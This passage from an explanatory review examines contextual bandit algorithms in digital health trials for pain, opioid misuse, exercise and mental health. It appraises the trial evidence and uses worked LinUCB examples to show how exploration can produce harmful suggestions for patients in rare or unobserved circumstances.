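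After three months, the adaptive group scored 0.72 points lower (better) than the comparison group, according to Healio. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.06 points lower to 0.62 points higher, so even its unfavourable end was well within the limit. At six months the difference was 1.24 points, and its confidence interval just reached zero. By then, 37% of the adaptive group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, against 19% of the comparison group. For pain intensity, the figures were 29% and 17%.

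Healio quotes the trial team's estimate that the adaptive programme needed only 30% of the clinician time of weekly 45-minute sessions. In the University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*, Piette says more cautiously that it took "less than half the therapist time". The estimate from simulations before the trial was 44%. In the adaptive programme, 82% of patients completed all ten weeks, against 57% in the comparison group. Recorded sessions are easier to fit into a working day than long calls, which may account for much of that gap.

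This is good evidence that the whole package worked about as well as standard therapy. The main outcome was a disability questionnaire that was not part of the algorithm's reward, so the algorithm could not have improved the main result merely by raising its own reward. Missing data were also only a minor problem, since the system had the information it needed for 94% of its decisions.

This comparison is much weaker evidence for the bandit, because the groups differed not only in whether an algorithm made the choices but also in their daily monitoring calls, the length of their sessions and the use of recordings. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, a trial would have to offer a comparison group the same three types of session, chosen by a fixed rule or at random.

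Other trials suggest that patients can do well with less therapist time and no bandit. MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain* describes a 2026 trial in which people who did the therapy on their own had less pain interference after four months than people treated by clinicians (mean scores of 5.26 and 6.23), an advantage that lasted for a year. ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026), which appears to cover the same trial, adds that the participants were veterans. In a 2025 trial described in ConsultantLive's *Remote CBT for Chronic Pain Shows Modest but Lasting Benefits*, therapy with a health coach beat a self-guided online course at three months, but not at six or twelve. A programme that gave most veterans recorded sessions from the start might have worked as well as the adaptive one.

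### Was it LinUCB?

Piette and colleagues planned in their protocol to use LinUCB, but the evidence that they did so is indirect. Healio reports only that the system calculated a score for each of the three options "using a multidimensional matrix", which fits LinUCB but also other methods. Healio also quotes the trial team as saying that an expert panel informed many design decisions, some of them "made with incomplete information", but it doesn't list the rules that applied. The rule about falling activity is therefore best treated as part of the plan, not as an established feature of the trial.

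Gajane and colleagues tested LinUCB in a simulation based on the trial's data, choosing it because it is influential and underlies other methods. They used the records of the 168 patients to build a model that turned features into expected rewards, added random noise, and generated 50,000 artificial patient interactions for each of 100 runs. The real programme had at most 1,680 weekly sessions to learn from. The reward model used a set of weights for each option, as LinUCB assumes, so the simulation could not show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

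Even under those favourable conditions, the algorithm failed to pick the best option in 12% to 17% of interactions, depending on which features it used. Gajane and colleagues tried ten values of α from 0.1 to 1, and 0.3 gave the highest average reward.

They mainly asked whether women, who made up 12.5% of the patients, did worse than men. With the eight features they tested together, women's average reward was slightly higher, at 0.457 against 0.446. Without the two questions on pain interference, it was lower, at 0.416 against 0.434, the largest gap in any of the six sets of features they reported. They say the clinical significance of such differences is unclear. Still, the result shows that leaving out features can reverse which group does worse, even when the algorithm's rules haven't changed for either group.

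### PowerED

*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, 2023) reports that PowerED used LinUCB. Between November 2018 and May 2021, the programme recruited adults who came to one of two emergency departments in Michigan with pain and reported any misuse of opioid painkillers in the previous three months. The paper analyses the 228 patients who received the intervention. Three quarters had chronic pain, and almost half had moderate to severe symptoms of depression.

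The exclusions again removed many of the people in most danger. PowerED excluded people with moderate or severe opioid use disorder, people in withdrawal and people at acute risk of self-harm. It also excluded pregnant patients, prisoners and patients being treated for cancer pain, among others. Depression alone was not a reason for exclusion.

Each week for 12 weeks, LinUCB chose a recorded motivational message of under five minutes, a recorded session of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute call from a counsellor. The context consisted of the patient's opioid misuse score, pain severity and number of substances used at enrolment, the session number, and more recent reports of pain and how much it interfered with daily life. As in the back pain trial, the system pooled data across patients.

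Piette describes the system as starting with an equal probability of choosing each session type and then adjusting the probabilities. The 2016 protocol describes its planned system similarly. Standard LinUCB uses chance only to break ties, so either the programmers added a random element or the description is imprecise. This matters when using PowerED as evidence about upper confidence bounds, because it is unclear how much of the exploration came from the uncertainty bonus.

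### The risk score

The algorithm's goal was to minimise a weekly risk score between 1 (best) and 7 (worst). Patients got up to five automated calls a week. If they had taken opioid pills in the past 24 hours, the call asked how often they had:

- needed to take more than prescribed, or to take it more often, to relieve pain
- taken opioids that belonged to someone else
- used opioids for other symptoms, such as poor sleep, anxiety or sadness

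They answered each question with 1 for "several times", 2 for "once or twice" or 3 for "not at all". The system averaged each answer over the week and calculated

$$\text{risk}=7-\big[(q_{\text{need}}-1)+(q_{\text{friend}}-1)+(q_{\text{symptoms}}-1)\big]$$

where the three $q$ terms are the weekly averages. A patient who answered "several times" to everything, every day, scored 7. Anyone who reported taking no opioid pills all week scored 1, and so did anyone who took them every day but denied all three behaviours.

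Averaging makes isolated incidents look small. If a patient uses opioids daily, answers all five calls, and takes a relative's pills several times on one of those days, the average for that question is 2.6 and the week's score is 1.4. If the patient misses that day's call, the score is 1. The formula also leaves out the number of pills and any use of heroin or illegal fentanyl, so a patient who switched from pills to street drugs could get the best possible score.

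### What changed as PowerED ran

Over the whole study, the algorithm chose the short recording 42% of the time, the longer one 35% and the counsellor 22%. Piette estimates that the counsellor's share fell as data accumulated, from 33.5% in the first five weeks, about the one-third that equal probabilities would give, to 16.4% after 125 weeks.

Reported risk fell over the same period, after adjustment for how far each patient was through the 12 weeks. The fall was clearest among the 48 patients with the highest misuse scores at enrolment, whose estimated weekly risk went from 2.3 at the start of the study to 1.3 after 120 weeks. This is roughly the difference between doing one of the three things "once or twice" a day and not doing it at all. Piette found no significant change in the other two groups.

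Piette concludes that the programme learned which sessions worked best while saving counsellors' time. The change in its choices shows that the algorithm responded to data, but not that it responded well. The counsellors' share of sessions would also have shrunk if the risk score had been too crude to detect what counselling achieved. In 81% of completed weeks the score was already 1, so no session could have improved it. When a counsellor's call and a recording had the same predicted score, the system always chose the recording. Combined with that rule, a reward that doesn't reflect the differences between options pushes patients towards less contact even if contact helps them.

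Patients also completed only 316 of the 539 counselling calls the algorithm assigned, or 59%. If the system credited each result to the assigned session rather than to what took place, its record for counselling included many weeks when patients received none. That would make counselling look less effective than it was.

The algorithm also didn't direct more counselling to the people who had reported the most misuse. It chose a counsellor for 21% of decisions in both the highest-risk and the lowest-risk group. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a bandit is designed to maximise benefit, and the people at highest risk may not be those whom an extra call helps most. But the equal rates make it harder to attribute the improvement in the high-risk group to better targeting of counsellors. The algorithm could still have matched sessions to patients better within that group, for example by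 pain or session number.

### Other explanations for the falling scores

The analysis compared patients who enrolled early with patients who enrolled late, without a separate comparison group, and attributed the difference to the algorithm's experience. Adjusting for session number accounts for changes during one person's treatment, such as natural recovery after a bad spell, but it can't rule out that the later patients or their circumstances differed from the earlier ones.

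They probably were, to some extent. The COVID-19 pandemic began about halfway through recruitment, and staff switched from approaching patients in the emergency department to phoning them afterwards. Piette points out that opioid deaths were rising at the time and that many patients had less access to care, which would tend to raise risk. This is a fair argument against the idea that life was getting easier for everyone, but it doesn't address the change in recruitment, which could have brought in people who were more stable or less willing to admit misuse over the phone.

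The high-risk group was also small. Its 48 patients each took part for 12 weeks of a 142-week study, so on average about four were in the programme at a time. A few unusually troubled patients near the beginning, or unusually steady ones near the end, could produce much of the trend. The statistical test allows for some of this variation (P = 0.02), but the estimate needs confirmation in a larger group.

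The data were also incomplete. Patients answered 51% of the daily calls, and in 27% of patient-weeks they answered none. The proportion of patients who answered at least one call fell from 89.5% in week 1 to 66% in week 12. Piette thinks some patients probably under-reported their risks. If patients who were misusing opioids were more likely to stop answering or to hide their misuse, the scores would understate the risk. That alone wouldn't produce a decline from early to late enrolment unless it became more common during the study, but it does make the scores less reliable.

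The analysis also measured success by the algorithm's own reward, whereas an independent questionnaire supported the result of the back pain trial. PowerED's algorithm received no medication records and no data on overdoses or unplanned emergency visits, so a fall in the risk score can't show that patients were safer.

### The comparison with usual care

PowerED included a randomised comparison, but the 2023 analysis left it out. The trial planned for 600 participants and enrolled 459, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Reducing Non-Medical Opioid Use*. Half were to get the adaptive programme and half "enhanced usual care", meaning pamphlets about opioid risk.

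The planned outcomes are more informative than the weekly score. MedPath's *Reducing Non-Medical Opioid Use*, another copy of the registry entry, lists the primary outcome as a standard measure of opioid misuse, taken one, three and six months after the emergency visit. The secondary outcomes include driving after taking opioids, behaviours that raise the risk of overdose, and further emergency visits. Both copies describe the trial as completed, but no results of the comparison seem to have appeared.

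Those results would show whether PowerED as a whole does more good than a pamphlet, but not whether LinUCB assigns counsellors better than a simple rule would, because the pamphlet group had no counsellors to assign.

### The risk of too little care

Clinicians had approved every option in both programmes. Neither algorithm could invent a treatment, change a prescription or suggest an exercise that might injure someone, so exploration was much safer than it would be if the options included strenuous workouts. The main danger was that a patient would get a recorded message when they needed help from a person. A short recording, though harmless in itself, could be unsuitable for someone whose misuse is escalating.

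The average results cannot rule this out. The back pain group as a whole did at least as well as the comparison group, but a benefit for most patients could hide a loss for a few who would have done better with weekly therapy. Both programmes also favoured the cheaper sessions, through the deductions in the back pain trial and the tie-breaking rule in PowerED.

The two designs treated patients who stopped reporting differently. The back pain protocol kept them in intensive therapy, and staff would phone them if they still didn't report. PowerED's algorithm chose the next session using the most recent week with data. A patient in hospital after an overdose would probably miss the automated calls, and if their last report had a reassuring score of 1, the algorithm would keep using that score to choose their sessions.

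## Do other exploration rules work better in health programmes?

Many health programmes that use a bandit choose partly at random, by Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy. No trial in patients seems to have compared either rule with a UCB algorithm, so the direct comparisons come from simulations. Several trials have instead tested whether a bandit does better than picking the same messages at random. The back pain trial could not test this because its comparison group had a different programme.

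### The PEARL trial

The largest of these trials is PEARL, which Google ran in 2024. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report how they randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. The participants were adults in the United States, aged 22 to 60, who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. The groups received:

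- no messages beyond Fitbit's standard notifications
- messages with a random theme at a random time
- messages chosen by a fixed rule, which favoured the barriers to exercise and the time of day that the user had named in a survey at the start
- messages chosen by a contextual bandit

Everyone in the last three groups got one message a day. Each message had one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which made 12 options. After the theme and time were settled, the app drew the wording at random from a bank of about 155 messages. Behavioural scientists wrote most of these. Language models drafted the rest, and the scientists checked them.

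The bandit used decision trees to predict the reward of each option. The reward was the change in the user's steps over the next 24 hours relative to their own baseline. The context included age, weight, survey answers and recent steps. The team retrained the model every week on data from the whole bandit group. They chose epsilon-greedy after a pilot phase because it was easy to interpret and compute.

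The figures below show how many more daily steps the bandit group gained than each of the other groups. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Bandit group compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 | 95% interval, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 | 46 to 374 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 | −15 to 309 |
| Fixed rule | +238 | +135 | −25 to 295 |

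In the first month, the bandit group did significantly better than the groups given random messages, the fixed rule or no messages. In the second month, which was the main test, only its lead over no messages was still significant. Lee and colleagues had not specified that comparison as one of their four primary ones, none of which gave a significant result. The intervals are compatible with a useful advantage over random messages and also with no advantage.

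All the differences are modest. The group without messages walked 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial, an increase larger than the bandit's lead over that group. Lee and colleagues think the lead shrank because the reward covered only the next 24 hours, so the algorithm was not rewarded for keeping people interested for longer.

The analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled, although the paper prints 68%. Lee and colleagues left out people who had recorded 8,000 or more daily steps before the trial, which should not bias the comparison because those steps were recorded before the messages began. But 1,522 people also withdrew, and the team excluded 1,511 for having too few days of data. A statistical test showed that the data were not missing completely at random, meaning that the gaps were related to other information recorded about the participants.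 The analysis includes 55% of the group sent no messages, 57% of the group sent random messages and 59% of each of the other two groups, so the comparison with no messages is more exposed to bias than the comparison with random messages.

It is also unclear how much the bandit explored. Lee and colleagues define epsilon as the probability of picking one of the 12 options at random, and set it to 0.7 or 0.8. On that definition, users got the option the model recommended only 27% to 36% of the time. But they also say that a lower epsilon means more exploration, which is true only if epsilon is the probability of following the model. In that case, users would have got the recommended option about 72% to 82% of the time. The second reading seems more likely, since few designers would build a model and then mostly ignore it. If the first is correct, the bandit group got mostly random messages,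 and its lead over the random group understates what the model could have achieved.

The fixed rule did no better than chance, but it may have been a poor rule. It sent many messages about opportunities in the user's surroundings, and these got the worst ratings. Users' comments suggest that these messages often referred to stairs or pavements when there were none nearby. A rule that took account of such complaints might have done better without any learning algorithm.

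### Trials of Thompson sampling

In the first trial of HeartSteps, the walking app, about 40 adults took part for six weeks. The app sent suggestions at random with fixed probabilities and did not yet use a bandit. The second version used Thompson sampling for its walking suggestions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm, which also tracks how many suggestions a user has already had so that it can send fewer to someone who might tire of them.

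*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022), the protocol for the second trial, describes a year-long study in which everyone gets the app. Such a study can show whether people walk more after a suggestion than after none, but not whether Thompson sampling beats another way of choosing suggestions. An algorithm that chooses at random will treat some users differently by luck, so apparent personalisation also needs checking. *Did we personalize?* (2023) proposes testing for this by resampling the data.

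DIAMANTE, a randomised trial in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, had a stronger design. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report it in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*. The trial had 168 participants, lasted 24 weeks and measured daily steps, according to the PEARL preprint (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*). One group got messages chosen by the algorithm, one got random messages, and one got only a weekly question about mood. In the final PEARL paper, Lee and colleagues describe the results of earlier trials like this one as typically modest, with effects that often faded.

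Some members of the DIAMANTE team also ran StayWell, a 60-day programme of text messages for mental health. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,121 adults. A learning algorithm fitted a separate regression model to each person's mood ratings and used it to choose the type and time of message. Symptoms of depression fell by 25% across the trial, but the falls did not differ significantly between people who got these messages, those who got random ones and those who were only asked about their mood. Without the other two groups, the improvement could easily have been credited to the algorithm. An unplanned analysis suggested a benefit for people with mild symptoms. The team had removed 97 people from the algorithm's group because a coding error had sent them the wrong messages,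 so that group was no longer exactly as randomised.

Oralytics, a dental programme, has fewer options. It uses Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a prompt before each morning and evening brushing, and the reward depends on how many seconds the person brushes (*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*). The team planned to include about 70 people for ten weeks, with 140 decisions each (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*). The trial ran from autumn 2023 to summer 2024 (*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2024). A randomised controlled trial was planned as a second phase, so the first is mainly evidence that the algorithm can run in practice.

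In *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2024) directly compared Thompson sampling with random choice. They recruited 1,100 users through the website of Mental Health America, a US charity, for an eight-week text-message programme. The algorithm decided, for example, whether a message should include a web link or a rationale for the exercise. Users rated how helpful the messages were.

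In the experiment on links, ratings averaged 0.76 under Thompson sampling and 0.68 under random choice on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Thompson sampling sent links slightly more often, but this accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, because its ratings were higher both with and without a link. It may have matched links to the right people and moments. The people who gave ratings may also have differed between the two groups, since only 230 users rated any messages and fewer than one message in ten received a rating. The ratings also did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

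The study does contain a useful example of exploration. In the first month or so, messages without a link happened to get slightly better ratings, so the algorithm sent more of them. Messages with links later got better ratings, and the algorithm switched to those. A greedy algorithm might have kept sending messages without links.

The differences in these trials may be small because the same option was best for nearly everyone. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, point out that personalising raises the average outcome only if different people have different best options, not just if an option helps some people more than others. They applied their test to a trial in which patients with chronic depression had received a drug, a form of psychotherapy, or both, and found no significant benefit from personalising. An earlier attempt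 to learn a personalised rule from the same trial had produced one that gave everyone the combination. In such a case, every sensible exploration rule would eventually choose the same option, and the rules would differ only in how many people received a worse one before then.

### Comparisons with UCB

*A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials* (Varatharajah and Berry, 2022) used records from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned 19,435 patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The simulation counted a treatment as successful if the patient left hospital alive within two weeks. The only context was whether the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The UCB rule resembled UCB1, with separate records for patients with and without the condition.

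Over 20 runs, Thompson sampling had 11% of the regret of random assignment, and UCB had 26%. Random assignment among four treatments gives 75% of patients something other than the best one. Based on the published ratios, that share would fall to about 21% with Thompson sampling and 34% with UCB. The paper's headline gain of 72.63% is the relative reduction in this share with Thompson sampling, and the reduction with UCB is 55.22%. Neither figure measures how many more patients would have recovered.

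A simulation like this can show how quickly each rule finds the best option in a world whose true success rates are known. Varatharajah and Berry took the averages in the trial records as the true rates and generated new outcomes from them. Some of the differences between treatments may have been due to chance, but the simulation treated them all as real. It also updated the records after every patient, although a real trial would enrol many more people before the first two-week results came in. We therefore can't tell from the simulation whether any patient would have lived longer.

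It also doesn't show that UCB is worse in general, because it tested only one size of bonus, and UCB rules often do better with a smaller one. On the Yahoo records, LinUCB got more clicks than epsilon-greedy, though much of its lead came from using context. The ranking of the rules depends on the tuning, the number of decisions and how much the options differ in average reward.

Some programmes may work best with almost no exploration. *Personalized Glucose Management With AI* (Hotta, Kytö and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that recommends how much carbohydrate to eat at a meal and how long to walk afterwards, from 60 combinations. It first predicts what the person will actually do, then how their blood glucose will respond. The reward is higher when glucose rises less. In simulations with epsilon-greedy, an epsilon of 0.01 gave the best results, provided the model started with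 answers to a questionnaire and glucose data from other people. Without that prior knowledge, so little exploration led to poor choices early on.

They then set epsilon to zero, which makes the rule greedy, and tried it on six healthy researchers. Each participant received preset recommendations for six days and then personalised ones for three. The average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.80, and five of the six improved. Since the personalised phase always came second, practice could explain part of the gain. The algorithm also updated its recommendations only once, so the pilot tested personalised advice more than continued learning.

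Hotta and colleagues decided against UCB because they thought it would have to try every option, and each trial required someone to wear a glucose sensor. UCB1 does have to try every option, but a LinUCB model with shared features can predict the reward of a combination nobody has tried, as their model does. Their objection therefore concerns how an algorithm estimates rewards rather than how it explores.

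### Why many researchers prefer random choices

A programme's designers often want to know afterwards how well each option worked. Suppose a message always adds 100 steps, and people walk 400 steps without it on dry days and 100 on wet days. The algorithm sends the message on 80% of dry days and 20% of wet ones, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The average is 440 steps with a message and 160 without, so a simple comparison gives an effect of 280 steps instead of 100. Random choices can help the designers correct this error if the system records the probability of each one.

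Inverse probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability of the choice that produced it. A message sent on a wet day, with a probability of 0.2, counts five times, while one sent on a dry day, with a probability of 0.8, counts 1.25 times. The averages become 350 and 250, which gives the correct effect of 100.

Plain LinUCB does not allow this correction because, apart from ties, it gives one option a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. If it sends the message on every dry day, there are no dry days without a message to give extra weight to. Researchers can still estimate the effect using a model of the rewards, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of the model.

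Guo and Xu (2026) also show in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* that LinUCB's choices may never settle down when the linear model is wrong. In their numerical examples, standard algorithms sometimes oscillated or settled into different patterns. The usual confidence intervals for the effects can then be invalid, however much data the programme collects. Guo and Xu prove that rules whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimates are steadier. An early exercise programme for people with type 2 diabetes used one such rule, Boltzmann sampling, which gives higher probabilities to options with higher estimates.

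Adapting assignments to earlier results can make effects harder to detect, even when the algorithm chooses at random, as Thompson sampling does. In simulations for the text-message study, Kumar and colleagues gave one option a real advantage and checked how often a statistical test detected it. With 100 observations, the test detected it 72% of the time under Thompson sampling and 87% under equal random assignment. With 1,000, the figures were 97% and 100%. The gap was larger when the best message depended on mood and the test looked for mood's effect on ratings. Even with 1,000 observations, the test detected that effect 47% of the time under Thompson sampling and every time under equal assignment, because the algorithm had sent most people in a good mood one version and most people in a low mood the other.

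Some designers therefore begin with a period of equal randomisation. The planned ADAPT trial will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks, and a learning algorithm will personalise activity suggestions for about half of them. During an initial week, the app will send each suggestion with a probability of 0.5, according to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026).

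### When results arrive late

Delayed rewards are another reason to choose at random. LinUCB updates an option's record only when the reward arrives, so until then it makes the same choice for everyone in the same context. Suppose that 100 people in the hypothetical pain programme have a flare on the same morning, another 100 have an ordinary day, and no results come back until the evening. The table shows how many in each group would get the interval workout, which the programme has never tried in a flare.

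| Rule | Ordinary day | Pain flare |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, α = 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 48 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

The figures for Thompson sampling are averages. They assume normal distributions whose means and standard deviations are the estimates and bonuses from the worked example. LinUCB sends the workout to all 100 people in a flare, although results from a few of them would have improved its estimates considerably. The same would happen over a longer period if a programme retrained its model only once a week, as PEARL did.

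Neither Thompson sampling nor epsilon-greedy is designed to protect people in a flare. Thompson sampling sends the untried workout to almost half of them. Epsilon-greedy sends it to only ten of the 100 because breathing has the higher estimate. If the workout's estimate had been slightly higher, 90 would have got it.

Designers can reduce the problem without adding randomness. The uncertainty bonus depends on the contexts in which the algorithm has tried an option, and these can be recorded as soon as it makes a choice. The programme can therefore shrink the bonus immediately and update the estimates when the rewards arrive. If it does, the workout's score in a flare falls from 1.452 to 0.878 after four people have received it. Breathing scores 0.906, so the fifth person gets the breathing exercise.

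### The case for UCB

UCB wastes fewer trials than epsilon-greedy on options that have already failed many times, which is an advantage when each trial takes up a patient's time.

An upper confidence bound rule's choices are easier to reconstruct than those of Thompson sampling. Given the same records and context, an auditor can calculate each option's score and confirm why the system picked one over another. With Thompson sampling, the auditor also needs the random draws, and the system may have picked an option because it happened to draw a high number. A clinician who has to explain a suggestion to a patient may reasonably prefer the fixed calculation.

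UCB can also be used when the user makes the final choice. *CAREForMe* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a framework for mental health chatbots that uses UCB to rank mindfulness and gratitude exercises for a given setting, such as home or work. The chatbot offers several exercises, and the user picks one and rates it from 0 to 5. New users see the exercises that have been popular across all users. After that, the rankings come from the user's own ratings, and later from those of people with similar preferences. Because users can skip exercises that don't appeal to them, exploration imposes less on them than it does in a programme that sends a single instruction. Yu and colleagues tested the system with simulated users, so their results are not yet evidence that it benefits patients.

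A programme could partly fix the statistical drawback by following LinUCB on 80% of decisions and choosing at random on the rest. With two options, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1, which is enough for inverse probability weighting. The probabilities could still jump back and forth whenever the scores swapped order, which is the kind of instability Guo and Xu warn about. Converting the scores into gradually changing probabilities would avoid the jumps but give up the fixed choices that make LinUCB easy to audit.

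## How can the algorithm come to make a harmful suggestion, and why may it not notice?

In the hypothetical pain programme, LinUCB suggests an interval workout during a pain flare because nobody has tried one during a flare. If the workout makes the flare worse and earns a reward of 0, the lowest possible, that one result is not enough to stop LinUCB from suggesting it again.

### Three workouts in 18 flares

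Each workout in a flare adds 1 to every entry of the workout's matrix $A$. A reward of 0 adds nothing to its vector $b$. After $k$ such workouts, its score in a flare is

$$\frac{9}{21+22k}+\sqrt{\frac{22}{21+22k}}$$

where the first term is the estimate and the second is the uncertainty bonus, with $\alpha=1$. Breathing keeps earning 0.5. After $n$ more breathing exercises in flares, its score is

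$$\frac{65+11n}{131+22n}+\sqrt{\frac{22}{131+22n}}$$

If the data from ordinary days stay the same, the scores develop as follows:

| Flare | Workout's score | Breathing's score | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.452 | 0.906 | Workout |
| 2nd | 0.925 | 0.906 | Workout |
| 3rd | 0.720 | 0.906 | Breathing |
| 17th | 0.720 | 0.723 | Breathing |
| 18th | 0.720 | 0.717 | Workout |

After the first failure, the workout's estimate falls from 0.429 to 0.209, but its bonus is still 0.715, so it stays narrowly ahead. The second failure puts it behind. Breathing then succeeds 15 times, and its bonus shrinks each time. By the 18th flare, breathing has an estimate of 0.499 and a bonus of 0.218, for a total of 0.717. The workout has an estimate of only 0.138, but its bonus of 0.582 brings its total to 0.720. The workout is therefore ahead again, although there is no new evidence that it is safe.

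The algorithm suggests the fourth workout on the 87th flare and the fifth on the 985th. After that, the workout scores 0.479 and breathing's score never drops below 0.5, so the algorithm never suggests a sixth. UCB1 would always suggest another workout eventually, because the $\ln t$ in its bonus keeps growing. A larger $\alpha$ causes more failures at the start. With the textbook value of 2.36, the algorithm suggests a workout on each of the first three flares.

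With pooled data, these flares may belong to different people, in which case each person gets one bad suggestion and no single person's history shows a pattern. If every user had a separate model with the same starting record, everyone who had 18 flares would get all three workouts. Pooling therefore reduces the total harm but makes it harder for a user or clinician to spot.

### Rare contexts

The algorithm suggests the workout in three of the first 18 flares, or 17%, but in only five of the first 985, or 0.5%. The number of bad trials grows much more slowly than the number of flares, so people in a rare context face a higher risk per decision than people in a common one.

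Running the programme for longer does not solve this. Suppose the designers add a yes-or-no feature for a rare heart condition, and no user so far has had it. On an ordinary day, the first person with the condition gets the breathing exercise, which scores 1.500 against 1.452 for the workout. If the exercise earns a reward of 0.5, its score for people with the condition drops to 1.204, so the second such person gets the workout. As with flares, thousands of trials with other people would make little difference.

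An option's bonus grows with the number of a person's features it has rarely been tried with. In the example, the workout's bonus is 1.02 for a person with one feature it has never been tried with, 1.43 for two and 1.75 for three. If the other options are equally untried, the algorithm tries them one after another. Patients with an unusual combination of illnesses are therefore among the most likely to be given an option just to gather information, and they are often also the patients a clinician would treat most cautiously.

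### New options

Li and colleagues use the term "cold start" for visitors with no history, but an option can also be new. A new option has an estimate of zero and a bonus of $\alpha$ times the length of the context vector. In the pain programme, it therefore scores 1 on an ordinary day and 1.414 in a flare. On an ordinary day, it outscores both established options, so the algorithm suggests it to the next user, whether it is a gentle stretch or a set of sprints. In a flare, the untried workout still ranks first at 1.452, but a single failure lowers its score to 0.925, and the algorithm then suggests the new option.

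The score is higher in a flare because the designers coded a flare as 1 and an ordinary day as 0, which makes the vector for a flare longer. With the opposite coding, the new option would have had its largest bonus on ordinary days. An arbitrary choice about how to code the context can thus affect who tries a new option first.

At launch every option is new, so all scores tie. If the first two users are both in a flare, one of them gets the workout, however the algorithm breaks the tie.

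### Predictions beyond the data

In the worked example, the flare feature is either 0 or 1, so workouts on ordinary days barely reduce the bonus in a flare. If the designers record pain as a number instead, those workouts do reduce the bonus, and the algorithm can become falsely confident about workouts in a flare.

Suppose the programme has tried the workout 1,000 times at each of pain levels 1, 2 and 3, with average rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, perhaps because mild stiffness leaves more room for improvement. LinUCB fits a straight line through these results. At pain level 9, the line predicts a reward of 0.85, and the bonus is only 0.16. The algorithm therefore has a high estimate and a narrow interval for a pain level for which it has no data. It would suggest the workout even without the bonus.

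A wrong model can also make the outcome depend on luck. Guo and Xu simulated two contexts, coded as −4 and 1, in which one option earned a reward of 1/2 and the other 1/12. Their version of LinUCB used a model without a constant term, so it had to predict rewards of opposite sign in the two contexts. It gave each option a probability of at least 1%. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 decisions each, the probability of picking a given option in the first context settled near one of two values, depending on early chance results. Two clinics using the same software on similar patients could therefore end up with different suggestions, even if one option were six times as good in every context.

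### Facts the app does not have

Suppose that one user in 20 has an eating disorder that the app does not know about, and that strenuous workouts feed a compulsion to exercise. The workout earns 0.6 for everyone else but 0.1 for these users, while breathing earns 0.5 for all. If $u$ stands for the missing fact, the algorithm can learn only the average

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]=\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a,u]$$

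which is 0.575 for the workout. More exploration makes this figure more precise, but it does not separate the two groups, because their contexts look the same. The algorithm settles on the workout for everybody. Its regret is then zero, since regret compares its choices with the best option for each context that it can see.

*A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit with Confounding Bias* (2023) treats sensitive information that people may not reveal as an unmeasured variable that affects the reward. A bandit can partly make up for the missing information if its context includes each user's past results, as in the back pain trial. But this works only after the user has done badly with the workout and the reward has reflected it.

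Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl argue in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* that when hidden factors matter, an algorithm may need data on what people choose for themselves as well as data from experiments, because a hidden factor can also influence those choices. For example, a user who always skips calorie-related messages may be revealing something that is not in the context. LinUCB would learn from the skipping only if the designers recorded it as a feature.

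Other missing facts raise or lower the rewards of all options together. Suppose a programme happens to suggest workouts during a calm fortnight, when they earn 0.60, and breathing exercises during a hard one, when they earn 0.45. Workouts look better, but breathing is the better choice in both fortnights, since it would have earned 0.65 in the calm one and workouts would have earned only 0.20 in the hard one. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) proves that Thompson sampling and UCB can both fail in this way if they ignore the context. *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (2018) proves that the regret of rules that do not choose at random, including UCB, can grow in proportion to the number of decisions if an unmodelled factor shifts the rewards of all options together.

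Random choices help with shifts of this type. Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, have the algorithm send a suggestion with probability $\pi$ and otherwise send nothing. They multiply the reward by $1-\pi$ if it sent one and by $-\pi$ if it did not. On average, the result is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(r(\text{suggestion})-r(\text{nothing})\big)$$

If a suggestion adds 50 steps and $\pi$ is 0.5, this comes to 12.5 whether the user would otherwise have walked 100 steps or 400. The baseline cancels out, however erratically it changes. But the method cannot help the users with an eating disorder, because the missing fact changes the effect of the suggestion itself. Randomisation would give a very accurate estimate of the average effect, but that average would be wrong for them.

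### Who bears the cost of exploration?

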